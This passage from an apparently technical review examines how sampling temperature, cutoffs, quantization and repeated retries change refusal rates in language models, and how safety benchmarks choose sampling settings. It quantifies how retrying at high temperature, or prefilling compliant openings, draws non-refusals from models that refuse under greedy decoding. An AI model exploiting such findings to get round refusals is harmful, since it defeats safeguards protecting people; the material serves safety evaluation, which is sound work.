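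Subject matter is another reason not to treat the flip rate as a measure of danger. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found by far the most instability in requests for copyrighted text. Of 112 such prompts, 89.3% were unstable, against 22% for hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Nearly half of the responses to the copyright prompts complied. For a provider, a model that sometimes recites a passage from a novel is a different problem from one that sometimes explains how to build a weapon. The category figures imply more unstable prompts than the study's overall total, so they can't give the exact share of unstable prompts that involved copyright. A provider would still want the results split by subject before judging how serious they are.

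### Why greedy runs differ

Greedy decoding should produce the same text whatever the seed, so the flips at T = 0 need an explanation. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses under all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, compared with only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The usual cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

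*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how batching can change a response. In fast serving software, the order of additions depends on the shape of the batch, so a request processed with others can get slightly different probabilities from the same request processed alone. If the top two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can swap them, and the rest of the response then continues from a different token. In a post quoted on Willison's blog, Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the variation in hosted models to changing server load, which changes the batch size.

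The effect of batching is erratic. In one demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered the same prompt alone and in four different batches. Three batches gave the same text as the solo run. In the fourth, a batch of eight identical prompts, the text differed from the solo run starting at the 58th token.

Numerical precision strongly affects how often a model's responses to the same prompt differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems under several hardware and batch configurations. Over 90% of its responses differed somewhere between configurations with BF16, a 16-bit number format common in serving, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16, another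 16-bit format, on the same hardware and found that greedy outputs differed for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

Most of these differences don't change whether the model refuses. In Larsen's test, Llama's greedy text varied for 26.6% of prompts, but its label varied for only 5.1%. For Qwen 2.5, the text varied for 82.4% of prompts and the label for 9.2%. Rounding can change a token choice only when the top candidates are nearly tied, so it can't overturn an opening token with a probability of 99%. If a prompt's label really does change at T = 0, the top tokens were nearly tied at some step, and the prompt deserves a closer look.

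The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampled at its default temperature of 1.0 and sometimes gave identical text different labels. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy responses to 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at T = 0 therefore came from the judge. If the same 5.8% applied to all 876 prompts, the judge would account for about 50 of the 81, though the 154 may not be typical. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to one prompt out of 643.

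This makes the 7.8% at T = 0 a poor estimate of how often refusals change under greedy decoding. The rise with temperature is more trustworthy because the same judge labelled the responses at every temperature, and constant noise would affect them all equally. The noise may vary somewhat, though, if responses generated at higher temperatures are harder to label. Setting the judge to greedy decoding would reduce the problem, as would labelling each distinct text only once.

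A provider can also prevent the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the SGLang serving program that gives the same results regardless of the batch and makes sampling with a fixed seed reproducible above T = 0. It slowed inference by about 34% on average, which is easier to accept in a test than in a live service.

### One response against five

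Larsen also measured how often a single response gets the same label as the majority of five responses at the same temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the Llama judge, the two matched 98.7% of the time at T = 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.

The chance that a randomly chosen response matches the majority label is the share of responses with that label, so these percentages are the stability index averaged over prompts at each temperature, not independent evidence. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, the index is 98.5% at T = 0 and 92.6% at T = 1, so about two points of the shortfall at T = 1 depend on the judge.

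Each response is compared with the majority of only five seeds, and it is itself one of the five, which makes single responses look more reliable than they are. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time and complies the other half. Five responses will split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and on average 69% of them will match the majority. The prompt therefore scores 69%, although a new response would match that majority only half the time.

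Five responses can also miss rare answers. If a model answers a prompt 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that all five responses are refusals and the prompt looks perfectly stable.

The majority label is also an odd standard of accuracy for refusals. If a model refuses a prompt four times and answers it fully once, the majority label is "refusal" and a single refusal counts as correct, even though a user who asked all five times would have the answer. Larsen's percentages measure how well one response reproduces the typical label, which is useful for ranking models, but they don't measure how well one response detects a model that will answer after retries.

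### Precision and temperature together

Many people run quantized models, which save memory by storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of the original 16. This introduces rounding errors. If those errors and a higher temperature each weaken refusals, the two together might weaken them more than either alone.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models from six families at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision and at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They collected about 322,000 responses across 161 configurations, or around 2,000 per configuration. Six judge models together labelled the results.

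Temperature affected the stability of decisions much more than it affected average attack success. Among vulnerable models, Prasad and Pal's measure of decision instability, DFR, reached 53.0% at T = 1, while average attack success changed only modestly. Larsen found the same pattern with fewer models and a smaller panel of judges. The 53.0% isn't directly comparable with Larsen's 19.4% because the first is a maximum and the second is a mean, and because any count of changed decisions depends on the number of responses per prompt and the number of labels the judges can choose from.

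Quantizing the models from 16 bits to 4 left attack success unchanged or lower for seven of the nine. The clearest increase was in SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Lower precision and higher temperature did not systematically compound. If lower precision alone added two points to a failure rate and higher temperature alone added three, compounding would mean that both together added more than five. Prasad and Pal's index of this effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, and they describe the combination as largely sub-additive, meaning that the joint effect was mostly smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

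Quantization usually has a neutral effect on safety behaviour, but the exceptions can go in either direction. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 4-bit copies under greedy decoding. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied 10.3 points less often than the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious in general but no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts, but when Kaya started its responses with eight tokens of compliance, it continued into harmful content 6.2 points more often than the original. The third model didn't change significantly in either test.

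Kaya's controls also help interpret flips. On the software Kaya used, repeated greedy runs of two of the models were identical token for token, so batching caused none of the variation. Kaya then made 8-bit copies, which assign almost exactly the same probabilities to ordinary text as the originals. With compliant openings, the judge's label still changed for 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, but about as many labels changed in each direction, and the overall rate of harmful responses didn't change significantly.

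Kaya concludes that a changed label on a single prompt is no evidence that a modification had an effect, and reports only shifts in the overall rate. Larsen treats the changed labels as the finding. They disagree mostly because they are answering different questions. Someone deciding whether a compressed model is less safe than the original needs the net shift, and should compare it with the shift from a change that ought to do nothing. Someone deciding whether users can get an answer by asking again needs to know how much the responses to each prompt vary. In that case, flips in opposite directions don't cancel, because an occasional new refusal on one prompt doesn't make it safer that another prompt now sometimes gets an answer.

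### The claim that greedy tests hide risk

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue more generally against testing with greedy decoding. They claim that greedy tests systematically understate the risk of harmful output, by a margin that grows as models become more capable.

The first claim rests on the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in repeated draws. If each response has a 0.9% probability of being harmful, that chance is 7% in 8 draws and 25% in 32. A greedy test that produces only the refusal would give an estimated risk of zero.

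This shows that greedy tests can miss risk, but they can also overstate it. If a prompt has a 60% chance of producing a harmful answer and the greedy response is that answer, the greedy test scores the prompt as a certain failure, though 40% of single samples would be safe. Larsen's compliance rate was lower at T = 1 than at T = 0, so the greedy test gave a more pessimistic estimate of average compliance per response. The claim that greedy tests miss risk is much stronger when users can retry, because any prompt with a reasonable chance of a harmful answer will eventually produce one.

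*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test of 50 harmful requests, each repeated 100 times at a temperature of 0.8 with no attack applied. By manual inspection, about 42% of the requests succeeded at least once. Three automated scoring methods gave 50%, 80% and 100%, partly because some of them counted incoherent text that contained words from the request. Repeated sampling exposed a real weakness, but the automated results differed by up to 50 points depending on the scorer. Even a scorer with a low false-positive rate per response will flag nearly every prompt if each is sampled enough times.

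In their safety experiments, Joshi and colleagues compare greedy decoding with sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. They use top-p 0.9 at both temperatures and take sets of 8, 16 and 32 samples. The prompts come from collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, with added versions that include role play or information about whether anyone will review the model's output. The paper's wider set of 17 models ranges from Phi-2, a small open-weight model, to GPT-4o.

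The top-p 0.9 cutoff fits the argument badly because Joshi and colleagues apply the formula to samples from the model's full probabilities. In the invented example, the cutoff would leave only the refusing opening at either temperature, so the answering opening that should appear in 25% of 32-sample sets would never appear. This design can find risk on prompts where answering and refusing are both fairly likely, but it is likely to miss rare answers to prompts that the model almost always refuses, which are central to the argument.

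The claim about capability needs measurements, because nothing in the formula makes harmful answers more likely from a more capable model. It also needs a fair comparison, because models that differ in capability usually also differ in refusal training, release date and developer, any of which could widen the gap between greedy and sampled results. The paper's measurements also call for some caution, because the caption of its summary table on reasoning refers to "simulated values".

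The other studies provide little support for the capability claim. Larsen's models all have 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to test it, and the largest was the most stable. Prasad and Pal found the greatest instability at high temperature in vulnerable models, but vulnerability isn't the same as low capability. For now, it is reasonable to accept that a model that passes a greedy test can still give answers it should refuse when users retry. The claim that the gap between greedy and repeated tests grows with capability is an untested hypothesis.

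## Refusals at temperature 2 in seven open-weight models

The repeated-sampling tests described so far stop at T = 1, the top of the range of typical defaults. Howard and colleagues tested mostly newer models at up to T = 2 and counted degenerate text separately. They wanted a method that protects refusals during sampling, and to judge it they had to measure how ordinary sampling affects refusals.

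The seven models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 4 models (E2B, E4B and 12B). The 2,650 prompts came from three public datasets: 200 from JailbreakBench, 450 from XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and 2,000 direct requests without jailbreak wording from WildJailbreak. According to the datasets' labels, a model should refuse 1,300 of the prompts and answer the other 1,350.

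Each model first responded to every prompt under greedy decoding. The prompts it refused (1,107 to 1,313 per model) became its test set. The researchers then sampled ten responses per prompt, each with a different seed, at T = 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and capped every response at 128 tokens.

A panel of three judge models classified each response as a refusal or non-refusal by majority vote. The detector for degenerate output flagged text that was repetitive, contained too few dictionary words or was very improbable according to a small language model. Three of the researchers also labelled 50 responses by hand, and the panel agreed with their majority on 45. In all five disagreements, the panel labelled the response a refusal and most of the researchers did not. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds, the study slightly undercounts non-refusals.

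### How many refusals survived

At T = 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of greedy refusals, averaged over the 21 combinations of model and dataset. The lowest rate was 83.98%, for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak, and the highest was 97.87%, for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench. The same average was 96.8% at T = 1 and 95.1% at T = 1.5. The loss at T = 1 was therefore 3.2%, about two fifths of the 8.1% loss at T = 2.

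Retrying a prompt makes at least one coherent non-refusal much more likely. The table gives the any-of-10 rate, here the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent non-refusal.

| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 1 rate as a share of T = 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.16% | 21.68% | 25.11% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.86% | 14.92% | 20.55% | 53% |
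| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.20% | 18.59% | 28.39% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.51% | 15.77% | 20.34% | 52% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.87% | 25.80% | 38.17% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.80% | 10.12% | 14.50% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.15% | 5.86% | 15.59% | 20% |
| Mean | 11.4% | 16.1% | 23.2% | 49% |

For most of these models, about half of the effect at T = 2 is already present at T = 1. The rate is zero by definition under greedy decoding. For Qwen2.5, it rises by 17 points at T = 1 and by only 8 more at T = 2. Llama's refusals, by contrast, hold well until somewhere above T = 1.5.

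Qwen2.5 ran with top-p 0.8, so at T = 1, apart from rounding effects, a sample could leave the greedy response only at a step where the top token had less than 80% of the probability. The non-refusals at T = 1 therefore came from uncertainty at some step that greedy decoding does not show, rather than from a very unlikely draw after a firm refusal.

Larger models were not consistently safer. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest, had the lowest preservation on every dataset except XSTest, where Gemma-4-E4B was lower. Among the three Gemma models, the 12B did best, but E4B did worse than the smaller E2B. A comparison of seven models with different settings can't test the claim by Joshi and colleagues that more capable models have a wider gap between greedy and sampled results, but these results don't obviously support it.

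### Why truncation matters

Whether the models produce readable text at T = 2 depends on the top-p and top-k cutoffs. Six of the models used both cutoffs, at the values their developers ship or recommend. Llama 3.1 ships with only top-p, set to 0.9. With that setting, the detector flagged 70.5% of Llama 3.1's responses as degenerate at T = 1.5 and practically all of them at T = 2. One would expect this result from software that applies temperature before top-p.

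Howard and colleagues therefore gave Llama a different rule, p-less sampling, which sets the cutoff at each step based on how spread out the probabilities are. Llama's row in the table is for this setup, not the shipped one.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing in a different model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They raised the temperature from 0 to 1.6 at top-p 0.9, and at 1.6 the model fulfilled no harmful requests. A test that counted only harmful answers would have given it a perfect score, but they attribute the result to degenerate text, not safer behaviour.

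Better truncation makes high temperatures usable for creative writing and makes the non-refusals readable. The cutoffs also complicate any ranking of the models. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 used top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, Qwen3.8 used 0.95 and 20, and the Gemma models used 0.95 and 64. In the invented example, the choice between 0.8 and 0.95 determined whether the opening that leads to an answer could be sampled, so Qwen3.8's large losses at T = 2 could partly reflect its looser cutoff. The two older Qwen models also ran with penalties on tokens that had already appeared, which further change the probabilities. Separating the model's effect from that of its settings would require running one model at several top-p values with the temperature fixed, but Howard and colleagues kept each model's cutoffs constant.

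Even with suitable cutoffs, the models still produced some unreadable, or degenerate, text. Howard and colleagues report only an upper limit. They grouped the responses by model, decoding method, dataset and whether a model should refuse the prompt, and degenerate text made up at most 7.18% of any group. That maximum came from ordinary sampling with Qwen3.8 on WildJailbreak, where preservation was also lowest, so degenerate text may account for a good part of that 16% loss.

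### The same prompts fail again and again

For Gemma-4-E4B at T = 2, pooling the three datasets, about 13% of the samples were not preserved refusals. If every prompt had carried that same risk on every independent draw, the any-of-10 rate would have been

`1 - (1 - 0.13)^10 = 0.75`

The observed rate was 38.17%, about half the predicted rate. Failures were concentrated on certain prompts, and the model refused many others every time. In the other six models, the observed rate was between 28% and 42% of the rate predicted by the same calculation.

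This overstates the clustering somewhat, because the 13% includes degenerate output and the any-of-10 rate doesn't. Equal risk across prompts could produce the any-of-10 rate of 38.17% if only 4.7% of the samples were coherent non-refusals and the other 8.3% were degenerate. That seems unlikely, because the degenerate share never exceeded 7.18% in any group of prompts for any model. If the share were 7.18% for Gemma-4-E4B too, 5.8% of its samples would be coherent non-refusals, and equal risk would produce an any-of-10 rate of about 45%. This bound is rough because the groups don't exactly match the set of refused prompts, but it suggests that some clustering remains even in an unfavourable case.

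Qwen2.5 allows a cleaner check because Howard and colleagues classify its responses to the harmful prompts it refused under greedy decoding. At T = 2, 6.2% of these responses were coherent non-refusals and 1.2% were degenerate or unclear. If every prompt had the same 6.2% chance of a coherent non-refusal per sample, the any-of-10 rate would be 47%. The observed rate was 25.11% across all of Qwen2.5's refused prompts.

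A limited set of prompts produces many of the non-refusals, which is fairly good news for providers because they can find and study those prompts. The results are less reassuring about the other prompts. A prompt with a 1% chance of a non-refusal will produce none in ten samples 90% of the time, so the 62% of Gemma-4-E4B's prompts that never produced a coherent non-refusal surely include some that would with more samples.

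Results also varied more between seeds than they would if all the draws were independent. On WildJailbreak, Gemma-4-E4B had 967 refused prompts and lost an average of 13.7% of its refusals. Independent draws would give a standard deviation between seeds of about 1.1 percentage points, but it was 5.1. One possible cause is that each seed supplies the same sequence of random numbers for every prompt, so one unlucky early number disrupts many responses at once. Whatever the cause, ten seeds over a thousand prompts provide less information than ten thousand independent draws.

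### Which refusals were lost

Greedy-refusal preservation counts the loss of any greedy refusal as damage, even when the request was harmless. Of Qwen2.5's 1,107 greedy refusals, 88 were on prompts labeled harmless in the datasets. The published figures imply that at T = 2 the model lost about 28% of its refusals on those prompts, compared with about 7.5% on the harmful ones. Some of the loss in the headline number therefore comes from the model answering questions it should also have answered under greedy decoding.

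The study's comparison with the dataset labels avoids this problem. On prompts that a model should refuse, the refusal rate at T = 2 was on average 3.0 points lower than under greedy decoding, much less than the 8.1% of greedy refusals that were lost. The difference arises partly because sampling also turns some greedy answers into refusals. On two of the three datasets, Gemma-4-E2B refused slightly more of the harmful prompts at T = 2. Qwen3.8's refusal rate fell the most, from 88.3% to 78.7% on WildJailbreak, though degenerate text counts as a failure there.

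Even with greedy decoding, the models failed to refuse between 3% and 26% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model and dataset. For a user who asks once, the model's training usually matters more than the temperature. A user who keeps asking can ignore the new refusals and wait for a non-refusal, so the any-of-10 rate rises much faster than the average.

High temperature also changed how often models answered harmless requests. Qwen3.8's rate of coherent answers to XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 94.4% to 82.8%. Degenerate text can explain at most 7.2 points of that fall, so the model must also have refused more of these prompts. Gemma-4-E4B's answer rate on JailbreakBench's harmless prompts rose from 71% to 76.6%.

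These figures don't measure how dangerous the non-refusals were, and Howard and colleagues don't report how many of the lost refusals became harmful answers in total. They do give a count for 31 unusual prompts, where the greedy response began as if complying and then declined. Of 310 samples on these prompts at T = 2, 104 were coherent non-refusals and the judges labelled 31 as harmful. If that ratio held for other prompts, most non-refusals would be harmless, but 31 unusual prompts are weak evidence that it does.

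The study also covered prompts to which a model gave a harmless answer under greedy decoding. At T = 2, the share of harmful samples on these prompts ranged from 0.72% for Qwen3.5 to 1.40% for Llama. These rates are low, but it's hard to tell how much temperature contributed to them, because the study reports no matching figure for T = 1 and judge errors could account for some of the samples labeled harmful.

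The 128-token limit makes all of these labels less certain, because a response can be vague for its first hundred tokens and become specific later, or start helpfully and then stop.

### Refusals in other words

Qwen2.5 increasingly refused in unfamiliar wording as temperature rose. On harmful prompts that it refused under greedy decoding, 72.5% of its samples opened with a known refusal phrase at T = 1, compared with 47.3% at T = 2. The share that the judge panel recognised as refusals of any kind fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. A test that searched only for known refusal phrases would therefore have shown a drop of 25 points instead of about 3.

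Howard and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict whether the greedy response would be a refusal from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. Using only the activations at the last token of the prompt, the classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.992 in all seven models. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. The wording of the refusal emerged later. When the researchers converted the activations of Qwen2.5's intermediate layers directly into token rankings, "sorry" didn't reach first place until the 22nd or 23rd of 28 layers.

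Much of the information about whether to refuse therefore exists before the sampler draws the first token. To see what temperature then changes, the study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into many features, and selected those that tend to be active when Qwen2.5 refuses. One such feature in a late layer was active at 48.7% of the first four response positions at T = 1 and 41.4% at T = 2. Comparison features that were about equally common in the training examples showed no such decline.

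The difference came mainly from samples that did not begin with the usual opening. At T = 2, the feature was active at 56.1% of positions in samples that repeated the first four greedy tokens, compared with 26.3% in samples that opened with a different known refusal phrase. Howard and colleagues interpret this as high temperature weakening refusal features. But they chose the features by comparing responses with and without refusal phrasing, so the features may track the wording of a refusal more than any tendency to refuse. The analysis is also correlational, since they did not switch the feature off to see whether refusals disappeared.

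### Reasoning models

Howard and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode, which writes out a chain of thought before the answer, in every tested model that had one. Reasoning can change refusals even when the sampling settings stay the same. Latif and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off under greedy decoding. The share of unsafe final answers was 1.7 to 9.1 points higher with reasoning on, though the difference at the largest size was not statistically significant.

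There is limited evidence for temperatures above 1. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the sampling settings of two smaller reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, and safety fell as temperature rose. For the 7B model, the share of prompts with five safe responses out of five dropped from 30% to under 20% as the temperature reached 1.2. Even before that drop, at least one of the five responses was unsafe for 70% of the prompts. This model had weak refusals at any temperature, so the result is weak evidence about models that refuse firmly.

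*PreSafe* trains a reasoning model to assess a request's safety before starting its chain of thought. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports tests of two models trained this way at different temperature, top-p and top-k settings. The training greatly lowered harmful answers at the default settings, but attack success still rose markedly above a temperature of 0.8 on a difficult set of jailbreak prompts.

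### Extreme top-p values

The two reasoning studies also varied top-p, which mattered much less than temperature. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect from top-p or top-k. The PreSafe models produced somewhat more harmful answers as the cutoffs loosened, and lost some safety at extremely high values.

*Code Red!* (2025) searched more broadly, using an optimisation program to look for the temperature, top-p, top-k and repetition penalty that produced the most harmful answers to programming requests from each of ten models. After ten steps per model, the settings had made little difference, though temperature mattered most. Ten steps is a short search over four settings, so it could easily have missed an unusual combination.

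High top-p values are more interesting than very low ones, which leave only the top token at most steps and so approach greedy decoding. Going from top-p 0.9 to no cutoff at T = 1 hardly changes the average in a model that often answers harmful requests anyway, but in a model that refuses as firmly as the one in the invented example, it determines whether a response can open with an answer at all. The finding that top-p has little effect comes largely from models with weak refusals, so it may not carry over to the models providers most want to know about.

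No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied top-p alone, up to its extremes, on a current model with strong refusals and many samples per prompt. Larsen's tests used no top-p cutoff and had no second top-p value for comparison, so they can't show how a cutoff affects refusals.

### Hosted models

No refusal tests of hosted models above T = 1 appear to have been published in these two years. Jiang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini-Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 only at T = 0 and at their default settings, which used temperatures of 0.7 and 1. At the default settings, Kimi responded five times to each of 60 harmful requests. Of these responses, 72.7% were safe, but all five were safe for only 41.7% of the requests. Both services had external safety filters, which may have made the models look safer than they are.

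Latif and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 without setting a temperature, and took one response per prompt. A judge model rated between 2.5% and 5.5% of the responses unsafe. Those rates are lower than for any of the small open-weight models in the comparison, but they don't show how the hosted models would behave at a higher temperature or after ten attempts.

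## Which sampling settings current safety tests use

The studies so far varied the sampling settings to see how they affect refusals. Public benchmarks mostly exist to compare models, and a single setting is convenient for that. Their scores describe refusals only at that setting, so it matters which one the designers picked and why.

### SORRY-Bench

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 models on 440 unsafe requests, ten on each of 44 topics. Most models responded once to each request, at T = 0.7 with no top-p cutoff. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini ran at T = 1 because the API did not let users change the temperature. A judge model labelled each response, and each model's score is its fulfilment rate, the share of requests it substantially helped with.

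The researchers chose 0.7 for two reasons. Commercial chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude sample at random by default, so sampling is closer to ordinary use than greedy decoding is. Earlier benchmarks also commonly used 0.7.

Xie and colleagues checked the choice by running the test three times on 26 open-weight models, and fulfilment rates varied little between runs. They also tested six models with greedy decoding.

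| Model | Fulfilment rate, T = 0.7 | Fulfilment rate, greedy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 23% | +1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 36% | +1 |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 21% | +3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 32% | 37% | +5 |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 65% | −2 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 65% | −3 |

They conclude that neither random sampling nor the choice between these two settings significantly affects their results. That is fair for ranking models, because the largest change is 5 points, while the 56 models range from under 10% to over 90%. Part of Vicuna's change may also be run-to-run variation, since the paper elsewhere gives Vicuna's standard rate as 35%. Other details of the test mattered more. Across five models, a system prompt that stressed safety lowered fulfilment by 8 to 16 points, and starting the response with a few words of agreement raised it by 19 to 58 points.

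The conclusion covers only temperatures from 0 to 0.7, though, and 0.7 sharpens the model's probabilities. In the invented example from the first section, it cuts the chance of an answering opening from 0.9% at T = 1 to 0.12%. If all 440 requests matched this example, a run would produce an average of about 0.5 answering openings at T = 0.7, 4 at T = 1, and 38 at T = 2 with top-k 20.

Running SORRY-Bench at a higher temperature would also require changing its labels. Xie and colleagues count every response that gives no substantial help as a refusal, including nonsense, so a model that produced only gibberish would get a perfect score.

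Xie and colleagues say that models should ideally be tested across a range of sampling settings, but that they lacked the time and resources to do it. Their judge, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, labels all 440 responses from a run in about 11 seconds on one graphics processor, so it could label thirty runs in under six minutes. Generating the responses would take more resources than labelling them.

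### Why the average barely moves

A stable fulfilment rate doesn't mean that the model treats each request the same way every time. Let p_i be the probability that a response to request i counts as fulfilment, and let N be the number of requests. The variance of a single yes-or-no label is p_i(1 − p_i). If the draws are independent, the variances add up, and the standard deviation of the fulfilment rate between runs is

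`SD = sqrt( sum_i p_i (1 - p_i) ) / N`

Because N is in the denominator, this is small for any large benchmark, no matter how unstable the individual labels are. The three invented models below each have an expected fulfilment rate of 35% on 440 requests.

| How the model treats the requests | SD between runs | Requests whose label changes in three runs | Requests fulfilled at least once in three runs |
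|---|---|---|---|
| Always fulfils 154, never the other 286 | 0 points | 0% | 35% |
| Always fulfils 132, never 264, and 44 half the time | 0.8 points | 7.5% | 39% |
| Fulfils every request 35% of the time | 2.3 points | 68% | 73% |

The third model's refusals are almost random, and a user who asks three times gets help with nearly three quarters of the requests. Its benchmark score would still vary by only about 2 points from run to run. The second model is more realistic, and its 44 uncertain requests barely affect the score. Counting the requests whose labels change across three runs would reveal the inconsistency in both models, without any further runs.

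The finding that random sampling barely changes SORRY-Bench scores is therefore compatible with Larsen's finding that many prompts get different labels on different tries.

Averaging over topics also hides changes. The models tested in SORRY-Bench fulfilled 9% to 11% of requests about harassment and crimes involving children or sex, but 74% to 80% of requests for legal advice or to promote religious and ethical beliefs. If a model goes from helping with one of the ten harassment requests to helping with two, its failures on a serious topic double, but its overall score rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

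### Lower and higher temperatures in other benchmarks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes shared benchmarks, used a much lower temperature in its first safety benchmark, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). According to Xie and colleagues, the consortium ran models at T = 0.01 to make their responses less variable. The benchmark's designers listed this as a limitation because a larger share of responses might be unsafe at a higher temperature.

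Setting T = 0.01 raises every probability to the power 100 before rescaling. For the firm refusal in the invented example, odds of 110 to 1 become a number with more than 200 digits, so sampling is effectively greedy decoding. But if two tokens have probabilities of 50% and 49%, the less likely one still comes up about 12% of the time, so this setting doesn't guarantee the same text on every run. It does make rare answers to firmly refused requests practically impossible to observe.

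*AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduced version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark. The temperature of 0.01 comes from v0.5, and the tests behind AILuminate scores may have used a different setting.

TrustLLM, another 2024 benchmark, uses T = 1 for free-text generation tasks. Xie and colleagues report that its designers wanted more diverse responses and cited the 2023 work in which higher temperatures made jailbreaks succeed more often. By that reasoning, a high temperature brings a test closer to the worst case.

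Newer measurements weaken the case for treating the highest temperature as the worst case. A provider that tested Larsen's models once per prompt at T = 1 would have measured the lowest compliance rate of the four temperatures. The highest temperature is a more plausible worst case when the test samples several responses per prompt and counts whether any is a non-refusal. The share of prompts with at least one non-refusal rose with temperature in every model that Howard and colleagues tested.

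A very low temperature suits a test designer who wants repeatable measurements, and a default setting suits one who wants to know what most users see. A score from either setting can mislead readers who treat it as a measure of refusals in general.

### What official guidance asks for

Three official texts are relevant to sampling settings. None explicitly requires a provider to test refusals at more than one temperature.

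The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary practices for voluntary adoption.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the NIST draft in some detail. The draft focuses on what models can do, though according to its introduction, many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. It recommends that evaluators document their test settings and consider publishing results for individual items alongside averages. It treats the number of trials per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

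The Princeton researchers object to that last point. They ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on agent tasks, five times per task, and argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. Average accuracy doesn't show whether an agent fails unpredictably or always fails the same tasks, in which case a developer can fix the failures one by one.

Their results are also relevant to Joshi and colleagues' claim that the gap between greedy and repeated tests grows with capability. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy on agent tasks rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Because these tasks were not harmful requests, the result is at most a reason not to assume that a more capable model refuses more consistently.

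The second text, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is more specific about sampling. The network, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, produced it as a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. Under its guidance, evaluators should document and justify their choices of temperature, top-p and top-k. It notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for reasons such as batching, and recommends several trials per item. Evaluators should also report the reasoning effort, the company serving the model and whether safeguards were on.

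That is most of what a reader needs to interpret a refusal rate. However, the document is only guidance, and it explicitly excludes refusal testing and tests of how likely models are to behave in certain ways. It is mostly about capability tests, where a refusal is a nuisance that lowers the score.

Its advice on finding unwanted refusals in a large set of transcripts reflects this difference in purpose. It suggests searching for refusal phrases, which may be good enough for spotting a problem in a capability test but is a poor way to measure refusals. In SORRY-Bench, keyword matching had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.37 with human labels, compared with 0.81 for the fine-tuned judge. Keyword matching would be less accurate at high temperatures, because models then refuse in less familiar words.

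The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also gives advice on combining trials, which applies better to refusal tests. Evaluators can average the trials, take the majority label or use pass@k, which counts an item as a success if any of k attempts succeeds. The network asks them to choose the method that fits what they want to measure and to say which one they used.

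### The EU code of practice

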